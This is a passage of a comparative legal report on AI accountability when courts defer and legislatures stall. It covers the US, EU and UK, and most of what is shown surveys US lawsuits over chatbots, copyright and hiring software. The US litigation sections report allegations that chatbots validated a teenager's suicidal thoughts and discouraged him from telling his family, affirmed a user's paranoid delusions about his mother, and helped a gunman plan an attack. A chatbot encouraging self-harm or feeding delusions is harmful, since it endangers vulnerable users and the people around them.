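# AI accountability when courts defer and legislatures stall: the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

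## What is accountability, and how can courts and legislatures leave it undecided?

AI accountability is the question of who must answer for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, and to whom. It comes up when a bank's software turns down a loan, when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and when a developer releases a model that can help someone break into computer networks. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, lawmakers have written some rules for such cases and postponed or abandoned others. People who think an AI system has harmed them still go to court, where judges mostly apply law that is older than the technology. Regulators publish non-binding advice, and the companies that build the systems write rules for themselves.

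Some courts have ruled boldly and some legislatures have acted, so the claim that courts defer, legislatures stall and nobody is held accountable may be wrong, or right only in places. Testing it requires a definition of accountability strict enough to show when accountability is missing.

### The four parts of accountability

Much of the writing on AI borrows a definition of accountability that Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, proposed for the institutions of the EU. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

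Two features of this definition matter for AI companies, which publish a good deal about themselves. Transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing a document does not guarantee scrutiny from anyone in particular. The actor must also face possible consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them. Without that possibility, Bovens argued, the actor is only volunteering information. He counted a ruined public reputation as a consequence, along with fines and damages. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an auditor reports waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

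*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same idea to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. Under clause 61 of the 1215 charter, the barons elected twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by armed force. Kun concludes that there is no accountability without sanctions. He sometimes treats the AI itself as the party being questioned, but in this report the actor is always a person or an organisation, since only they can pay damages or obey an order.

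Neither scholar lists a standard as a separate part, which matters when a technology is new. A company could open all its files to a judge, and the judge would still have no standard to measure its conduct against. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), does include standards, and its definition requires every element to be present. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who also counted "formulating and applying normative standards" as part of holding someone to account.

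Accountability therefore has four parts: a standard that the actor must meet, information about what the actor did, a body that can judge it, and a consequence. A governance gap is a harm or a decision for which at least one of these parts is missing. In the case of the refused loan, the law may forbid lenders to discriminate by ethnicity, the bank may have to show how its software scored the applicant, a court or regulator may hear the complaint, and the bank may have to pay or change the software. If the bank can keep the scoring secret, there is a gap, however good the other three parts are. A weak standard still counts as a standard, so this test does not identify laws that demand too little.

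### Where standards come from

A binding rule is one that a court can enforce against a person who breaks it. Legislatures make such rules directly and also give agencies and ministers the power to make them. Guidance is a regulator's published view of what existing law requires, and it does not itself bind courts or companies.

If a regulator issues guidance that employers should test their hiring software for bias every year, an employer that skips the bias test does not break the law by skipping it. If a rejected applicant sues, the judge decides what discrimination law requires and may find the regulator's view persuasive or set it aside. The guidance still has some effect, because employers can learn from it what the regulator is likely to investigate, and because the statute behind it is binding. Under the four-part test, though, the regulator has only proposed a standard, and any consequence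 has to come from the statute.

Legislatures can leave the standard unsettled by never passing a law, by passing one and then delaying the date it applies, or by stopping other lawmakers from acting without supplying a rule of their own. The last danger is greatest in a federation. In the United States, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is known as pre-emption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, cites tobacco as a warning, because weaker federal regulation pre-empted states' efforts to respond more forcefully to the harms of smoking. If Congress barred states from regulating AI and wrote no rule of its own, the public would have less protection than smokers, who got a federal warning on the packet.

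### Old law and new technology

The same report on California policy describes what tends to happen when nobody has written rules for a technology. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant to count the machines on the internet, but he lost control of the program, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them. Researchers had known for years that networked computers were insecure, and a 1976 article had counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 alone, with an average loss of $544,000. Policymakers had still kept responding to one incident at a time.

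So the matter went to a criminal court, where Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He was sentenced to probation, a fine and community service. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that oversight can exist without targeted legislation. It falls largely to the courts, which apply tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), contract law or criminal law, while regulators with broad powers cover what they can.

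The example fits the lesson a little less neatly because Congress had passed the statute only two years earlier. Morris's case met all four parts of the test, since he broke a standard, a trial brought out the facts, a court judged him and he was punished. But prosecuting one programmer could not fix the weaknesses he had exploited, which became harder to remove as the internet became a commercial network.

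Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, argues that American lawsuits over AI already amount to a form of regulation, and that policymakers are wrong to treat courts and regulation as alternatives. She examines fourteen private lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) filed by October 2023, many of them about copyright.

She describes two ways such cases regulate. First, judges make law as they decide disputes, because a principle that settles one case guides the next. They do so even under the Copyright Act, because Congress left them to develop some of its central concepts, including fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. Second, companies adjust to rulings, including those that don't cover them. If a court finds that a developer may copy a certain kind of data, others may take the decision as permission to do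 the same. If it finds the developer liable, they may settle their own cases or drop a product.

Solow-Niederman uses "regulation" for any constraining effect, intended or not, and in that sense it is hard to deny that the lawsuits regulate. Accountability requires more, since a company may change its behaviour out of fear of a lawsuit without explaining itself to anyone. She also reports that many of the plaintiffs were well-resourced authors, artists or companies, that most of the cases sat in one federal district in northern California, and that courts tended to dismiss privacy claims unless the plaintiff could show a concrete injury. People whose losses are small or hard to prove may therefore benefit little from this regulation.

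### What courts may do in each system

American federal courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, and Congress cannot reverse such a ruling by passing an ordinary law. But the Constitution allows them to decide only actual "cases" and "controversies", a limit that the American judge Diane Sykes stresses in a 2014 lecture (Sykes (2026), in *Minimalism and Its Limits*). A plaintiff must therefore have standing, which requires a personal injury and not just an objection to someone's conduct. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Lower courts decide most federal cases. *Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, compares the nearly fifty thousand cases that federal appeals courts decide in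 a year with the 57 argued cases that the Supreme Court decided in its 2020 term. Each state also has its own courts, and negligence law, on which many people harmed by a product would rely, is mostly state law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on what EU law means and can annul EU legislation that breaches the EU's treaties or its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Private disputes usually reach it through a preliminary reference. A national court that needs to know what an EU law means, or whether it is valid, pauses the case and sends the question to the Court of Justice. Any national court may do this, and a court from which there is no appeal generally must. Once the Court of Justice has answered, the national court finds the facts and decides who wins. The answer guides judges in all member states. But the Court can answer only what national judges ask, and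 the exchange usually takes more than a year. Individuals can challenge an EU law directly only under strict conditions.

UK courts work under parliamentary sovereignty, the principle that Parliament can make or unmake any law and no court may strike down its Acts. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must read legislation compatibly with human rights where possible. If they can't, the higher courts may issue a declaration of incompatibility, but the legislation stays in force until Parliament changes it. Judges have much more power over the government. They can quash a minister's decisions or regulations that go beyond the powers Parliament granted. They also develop the common law, including negligence, case by case. The UK left the EU in 2020, and since the end of that year its courts have referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice only in a few leftover categories of case.

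These differences change what judicial restraint means. A British judge who says that only Parliament can remove a statute is describing the limits of a judge's power, while an American judge who leaves a statute's validity to Congress has usually chosen to defer.

### Sunstein's minimalism

The best-known theory of that choice comes from Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School. His *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword* (1996) gives a qualified defence of "decisional minimalism", in which a court offers the narrowest rationale that will support the outcome. A minimalist ruling can be narrow, settling the dispute at hand without laying down a wide rule for future cases. It can also be shallow, resting on reasons that people of different convictions can share rather than on a deep theory of what the law is for.

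If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a medicine and the patient falls ill, a narrow ruling would hold the company liable because it advertised this chatbot as a substitute for a nurse. A wide ruling would hold that the makers of chatbots are liable for harmful advice. The ruling is shallow if it relies on the fact that the advertisement was plainly false, and deep if it settles whether a chatbot's words are a product, like a faulty toaster, or speech, like a book. Width and depth are independent, so a court can announce a wide rule for shallow reasons.

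Sunstein defends narrow and shallow rulings on practical and democratic grounds. They take judges less effort and make judges' mistakes less damaging. They also leave the public room to argue about fundamental questions and show respect to citizens who disagree. He developed this case in *Playing It Safe*, his New Republic review of a book by the law professor Lisa Kloppenberg, who wants the Supreme Court to stop avoiding hard issues. He pointed out that nine judges may agree on who should win and on little else. They may also lack information, since each litigant describes its own situation and has no reason to describe anyone else's. One of his examples was speech on the internet, where it might be too early to commit the country to settled principles.

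Sunstein recommended judicial minimalism only in some areas. In others, such as contract and property, people must plan ahead, so a clear rule can matter more than an ideal one. *Beyond Judicial Minimalism* (Sunstein, 2013) adds that small steps can increase the total burden of deciding and shift it to others who make large errors. Critics such as Sykes reply that a theory with so many exceptions gives judges little guidance.

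Minimalism and deference overlap, but they are different. Deference is a court's choice to leave a question to the legislature, or to accept the judgment of the executive or an agency. A ruling against the government on a very narrow point is minimalist but hardly deferential. If a court announces that judges will never review a whole class of government decisions, it defers in a very broad ruling.

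### Five ways to leave a question open

A case can end without an answer to its main question. Suppose that Anna applies to rent a flat. The landlord's screening software scores her as a bad risk, and the landlord turns her down. She sues the firm that made the software, arguing that the software marks down people from certain neighbourhoods and so, in practice, people of her ethnicity. The main question, whether the maker of such software is liable for discrimination, matters to everyone who rents. In the outcomes below, the court defers only when it leaves the question to the legislature or accepts the executive's judgment.

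**Ruling on another ground.** The judge finds that the firm never gave Anna a notice that consumer law requires, and awards her damages for that. The firm still does not know whether its scoring is lawful. The other ground may also be procedural. In The New Republic, Sunstein recalls an environmental group that wanted the Supreme Court to decide whether the Endangered Species Act covers US government actions abroad. Two members said they hoped to observe the threatened animals, but they had no definite plans to travel, so the Court found no standing and did not decide the question.

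**Pointing to the legislature.** The housing statute in Anna's case applies to "landlords and their agents". The judge decides that a software firm is neither, and that only the legislature can lengthen the list. It matters a great deal who loses while the legislature decides, and in this case Anna does. By contrast, in 1999 the Supreme Court of Israel held that the security service could not use physical coercion on terrorism suspects without a statute permitting it. The court took no stand on whether a statute could do so, and the suspects were protected as long as the legislature did not act.

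**Accepting the executive's judgment.** Now suppose that Anna applied for public housing, and that the housing ministry chose the software and certified it as accurate. The judge asks only whether a reasonable official could have issued the certificate, and finds that one could. Anna has had a hearing, but the ministry's opinion of its own choice has decided the case. The missing part of accountability is a body that judges the software for itself.

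A court can leave a question undecided without any judge intending to, because the case takes years. Anna asks for an order to stop the firm using the program. The firm contests every step and appeals twice. By the sixth year it has replaced the program, and the judge dismisses the case because there is nothing left to stop. Something similar happened to Maria-Kelly Yniguez, an insurance claims manager for the state of Arizona, who challenged a law that made English the state's official language. She had left her job by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, which held that the dispute was no longer live.

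A week before the trial, the firm offers Anna a sum of money. She accepts, agrees to keep the terms secret, and withdraws her case. The parties are entitled to settle, and doing so may well be right for Anna. Solow-Niederman counts the motives for settling among the forces that can open or close the way to further regulation, and here they close it. The firm has faced some consequence by paying, but the program's test results stay in its files. No judge has ruled on the program, so the next applicant who sues will have no ruling to rely on.

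## What have American courts decided about AI, and what have they avoided?

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether an AI company must pay for harm caused by its system. It came close in 2023, in two cases about software that recommends videos and posts, and in 2024, in a case about software that ranks and removes them. In March 2026 it declined to hear a dispute over a picture made by a computer program. Trial judges have to handle whatever people file, unlike the justices, who choose almost all of their cases. Trial judges have answered more questions about AI, but their rulings bind only the parties to each case.

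### Section 230 and the recommendation cases

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post on them, by barring courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of that information. If a customer posts a false accusation about a restaurant on a review site, the restaurant can sue the customer but not the site. The protection does not cover material that the company is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing. This distinction is fairly easy to apply to a site that only displays other people's words. It is harder to apply when the company's software recommends a video to a user, and harder still when the software writes the text.

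Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google under a federal statute that lets victims of terrorism sue those who help terrorists. They argued that YouTube had hosted the group's recruiting videos and that its software had also recommended them to viewers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred most of their claims, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the immunity covers recommendations. It heard the case in the same week as *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under the same statute.

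The Court decided both cases on 18 May 2023. In *Taamneh* it ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding a terrorist attack requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and that software matching any kind of content to any user likely to want it did not meet that standard. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Court issued a three-page unsigned opinion. It declined to interpret Section 230 because the family's complaint seemed to have little chance under the test in *Taamneh*, and it sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

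The justices had shown some reluctance at the hearing. Elena Kagan remarked that they were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet", and Brett Kavanaugh asked whether it would be better to leave any change to Congress. Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program writing poetry or polemics would be creating content and so would fall outside the immunity. None of these remarks went into the opinions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the result, added that the rulings were narrow and that different facts might lead to a different result. Online platforms kept the broad immunity that lower courts had given them, and the Court did not decide whether a recommendation, or a chatbot's answer, counts as the company's own content.

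### Whose speech is an algorithm's choice?

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms remove, rank and label their users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argued that the laws breached the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld the Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court set both rulings aside because neither appeals court had worked out what else the laws covered, such as private messages or online marketplaces. NetChoice had challenged each law as a whole, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones.

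After deciding to send the cases back, the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. It expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked, without answering, whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool decide which posts are hateful. If nobody does, a legislature could more easily regulate what the tool does, and the same reasoning might apply to a chatbot's replies.

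### The picture without an author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a program called the Creativity Machine and applied to register copyright in a picture it made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the program as the author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the Office that a work must "be authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

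The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler did not decide whether the lower court was right. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026), a law firm's note, notes that the Court remains free to consider the human authorship question in a later case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the justices, had advised them not to hear Thaler. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the debate had wanted clarification, and one group told the justices that "continued silence by the Court on this issue is no longer helpful".

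Thaler's case was poorly suited to settling the question most artists care about, which is how much a person must add to a work made with AI to get copyright. He had disclaimed any human contribution, and few people who use AI would do that. The appeals court saw no need to decide how much is enough, or whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. Thaler's defeat does not settle the claim of Jason Allen, an artist who sued in Colorado in 2024 after the Copyright Office also refused to register his prize-winning picture, which he says took at least 624 prompts.

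### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have forced trial judges to consider what kind of thing a chatbot is. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose bots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle her to a legal remedy.

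One dispute was whether the app is a product. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. American courts have generally refused to apply this rule to ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms they had picked. It held that the book's contents were not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI is a product for Garcia's claims about its design, including its failure to check users' ages, but she did not extend that holding to the ideas its characters expressed.

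The companies also argued that a chatbot's replies are speech, which users have a First Amendment right to receive. Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' rights, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the replies were speech. She drew on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. The companies could have made the argument again with more evidence.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a commentary by the technology lawyer Lena Kempe, calls the ruling a "game-changer" and highlights the claims against Google. Conway let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of the product and had substantially assisted Character Technologies by providing the cloud computing on which the app ran. If that theory holds, other suppliers of computing power could face suits over their customers' chatbots. But Conway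 decided only that Garcia's claims could go forward and, as Kempe notes, did not address Section 230. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on products or speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

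OpenAI faces far more of these suits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT became the closest confidant of their 16-year-old son, Adam, over several months. They say it validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family find out. He died in April 2025. The Raines blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model he used, including its persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and tendency to agree with the user. They also accuse Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of bypassing the company's safety procedures to rush the model to market.

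The plaintiffs claim, in both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They also bring claims for unfair competition and wrongful death, and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate. They want damages and an order requiring safeguards for minors. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times. None of these claims has gone to a jury. The judge or jury will have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective, and whether the design caused Adam's death, given that he took his own life.

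Other families sued in several Californian counties, and seven plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage the cases together. Their lawyers told the court that there was little appellate authority on harm from chatbots and that separate judges might give inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it, as did the bank that represents the estate of a Connecticut murder victim. Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases on 3 February in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file a motion to obtain evidence or to challenge the legal basis of a claim. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the order as the start of large-scale product litigation.

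The number of coordinated cases has kept growing. In July 2026, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Lawyers for the plaintiffs expected fifty or more, and the litigation could last for years. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counted five new complaints by private plaintiffs and eight by state attorneys general in one week of October 2026. The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three suits in San Francisco that week, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described his father's case on 1 December, it was still uncertain whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

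### The murder-suicide in Connecticut

In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, and representatives of both estates say it confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. First County Bank, the executor for Adams, sued in state court in San Francisco, and Murphy included its case in the coordinated group. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in the same city.

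OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss Lyons's case or stay (pause) it while the state case proceeded. A 1976 Supreme Court decision about water rights on the Colorado River allows federal courts to do this when a state court is already handling substantially the same dispute. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) notes that they may do so only in "exceptional" circumstances.

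On 13 April 2026 Seeborg refused. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. A design defect that fed Soelberg's violence towards his mother might differ from one that fed his violence towards himself, and OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. The five-page ruling left every question of liability open, but it meant that two courts applying largely the same Californian law could reach different conclusions about the same conversations. The families' lawyers had asked for coordination to avoid that kind of conflict.

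### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in a federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. Her case is harder to win than the suicide cases because the victim had never used the chatbot. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting.

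American law does not usually require one person to protect another from a third person's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable victim must take reasonable steps to protect that victim. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt the rule in 1991. To win on this point, the widow must persuade the judge that a company whose product holds long private conversations owes outsiders a duty that a Florida psychiatrist might not. She may do better by arguing that OpenAI's own design increased the danger, because she would then be complaining about something the company did as well as its failure to warn.

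OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. In October 2026, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported the widow's reply that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Courts have usually refused to hold publishers liable when a reader imitates something violent. The main exception is *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant to help murderers, and the case later settled. As of October 2026, the widow's claim was still in written argument, and the court had not ruled on the duty to warn or on speech.

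In May 2025 a Georgia court issued a final ruling for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had generated, in response to a journalist, a false claim that somebody had accused Walters of embezzlement. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, single out the context of the exchange, ChatGPT's disclaimers and the absence of actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. The journalist had seen the warnings and soon established that the accusation was untrue. A person whose neighbours believed a similar fabrication might fare better, so the case does not establish that a chatbot's output cannot be defamatory.

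### Copyright

Copyright has produced more lawsuits over AI than any other field of law. Developers train language models by copying enormous amounts of text, and their main defence is fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.

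In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in northern California held that the training was highly transformative and a fair use. Scanning printed books that the company had bought was also fair use. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he held that a later fair use did not excuse that. He planned a trial on what Anthropic owed for the pirated books, and allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright holders.

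The potential damages then made a trial very risky for Anthropic. American law lets a copyright owner claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class eventually covered about 480,000 works, so the possible award ran from roughly $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

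*Bartz* had all four parts of accountability: copyright law supplied a standard, the lawsuit exposed the pirated library, a judge ruled on it, and the company paid. But the case settled, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's rulings on training or piracy. A trial judge's rulings do not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same district, demonstrated this two days after Alsup ruled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models, including on pirated books. Chhabria ruled for Meta and agreed with Alsup that training is transformative, but he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to the market. Alsup had compared authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many rival books. Chhabria rejected the comparison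 because one person using a language model can produce far more competing works than a class of schoolchildren could.

Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that an author could win by showing that books written with AI were flooding the market and reducing sales of books by people. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would therefore be unlawful in many cases. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely argued the point and had offered no useful evidence for it. He wrote that his ruling stood only for the proposition that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had failed to build a record for the right one. Because the case was not a class action, other authors could still sue Meta. He also left for later a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

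| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Training on books | Fair use | Fair use on this record, but often unlawful |
| Pirated copies | Keeping them as a library is not fair use | Downloading them in order to train is fair use on this record |
| Flood of competing books | Not a harm that copyright prevents | Potentially the decisive harm |
| Who gained or lost | A class, which received $1.5 billion | Thirteen authors, who lost on fair use |
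| Appellate ruling on training | None | None |

An appeals court ruled on AI training in September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, trained a search tool for lawyers on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to judgments in its Westlaw database. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, decided in 2023 that a jury should consider fair use, but later changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025).

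The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* identifies it as the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Its reach is disputed. The judges thought the dispute came down to familiar principles, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. They also stressed that it did not concern generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had already listed how the case differed from those about generative AI: Ross's tool did not generate text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the tool competed directly with Westlaw.

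Mills reads the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Such a rule would cover most publishers, several of which have sold licences to OpenAI, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the judges' effort to keep their ruling narrow. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, expects the reasoning to carry over to generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to writing, disputes the holding that headnotes qualify for copyright at all. As of December 2026, no appellate court had settled the question that Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about.

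### Mobley v. Workday

The refused tenant in the previous section lost because the judge found that the software firm was neither a landlord nor a landlord's agent. A federal judge in California rejected the same kind of argument in a real case about jobs. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems that run on Workday's personnel software, and employers turned him down every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability.

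Federal discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers. Workday said it was none of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. But she held that it could be an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed it a traditional part of their job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Ordinary software such as a spreadsheet would not meet this test. She reasoned that if the law treated software decision-makers differently from human ones, employers could avoid it by using software.

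Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. She kept the claim that its tools had a disproportionate effect on protected groups, which does not require intent. In May 2025 she also let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty who chose to join. That group could be very large, since Workday told her that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. She has ruled that a vendor can be liable for biased screening, but neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools are biased. When she made the rulings, no appeals court had endorsed her view of who counts as an agent.

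*Mobley* goes further than *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a federal agency's suit against a tutoring company whose application software rejected older candidates. Jamison and Chelle conclude from that case that employers remain responsible when software decides. The principle is probably right, but the company settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no judge had to adopt it. In the summer of 2026, according to an August Techdirt report, the Ninth Circuit similarly held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law, though it can be difficult to work out which person.

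### How each question stayed open

Courts most often left a question open by ruling on another ground. *Gonzalez* is the clearest example, because the family's claim was so weak that the justices did not need to interpret Section 230. The Supreme Court decided *Moody* on the way NetChoice had framed its challenge, and the district court decided *Kadrey* on the thirteen authors' lack of evidence. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway similarly postponed the speech question to a stage that the case never reached. These rulings are minimalist in Sunstein's sense, at least in their results, but the opinions in *Moody* and *Kadrey* also gave much advice that was not strictly necessary.

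Courts did not defer to legislatures or agencies in most of these cases. Kavanaugh's question about Congress comes close to deference, but *Gonzalez* does not rest on a choice to leave the matter to the legislature. The appeals court that ruled against Thaler interpreted the Copyright Act itself instead of relying on the agency's judgment. It pointed out that the Act measures the length of copyright by the author's lifetime and assumes that an author can have heirs and sign documents. When the Supreme Court refused the case, it followed the government's advice without adopting the government's view of the law. Seeborg declined a request to give way to another court, which is different from deferring to a legislature or the executive. Lin interpreted the existing list of defendants, though she could have told Mobley to ask Congress for a longer one.

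*Garcia* and *Bartz* both ended in settlements. Because *Bartz* was a class action, a judge had to approve the terms, and the public knows how much the settlement paid for each pirated book. But Garcia's lawyers negotiated for one family, and her settlement produced no public figure and no finding. In 2024 SafeRent, a company that scores tenants, settled a class action over alleged discrimination for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring some applicants who pay with housing vouchers. Anna, the tenant in the earlier example, would have learned something from that agreement even though no judge had ruled on the scores.

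The remaining cause is the passage of time, which can make a case moot. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten days after Murphy froze the Californian cases. The company may now argue that an order to redesign that model would be pointless, much as the Supreme Court held that Maria-Kelly Yniguez's case had ended when she left her job. It cannot make that argument against a claim for damages, because withdrawing the model does not undo the loss of a child. The Raines can therefore still insist on a ruling unless they settle or drop their claims.

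## Have British and European courts been more willing to decide?

British and European judges have made rulings on facial recognition and credit scoring that affect many people besides those who sued. But the UK Supreme Court, the EU's Court of Justice and the US Supreme Court have not ruled on whether a developer may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. This difference seems to depend more on the law the judges had to apply, who could bring the case and what the evidence showed than on how bold they were.

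### Thaler and the machine inventor

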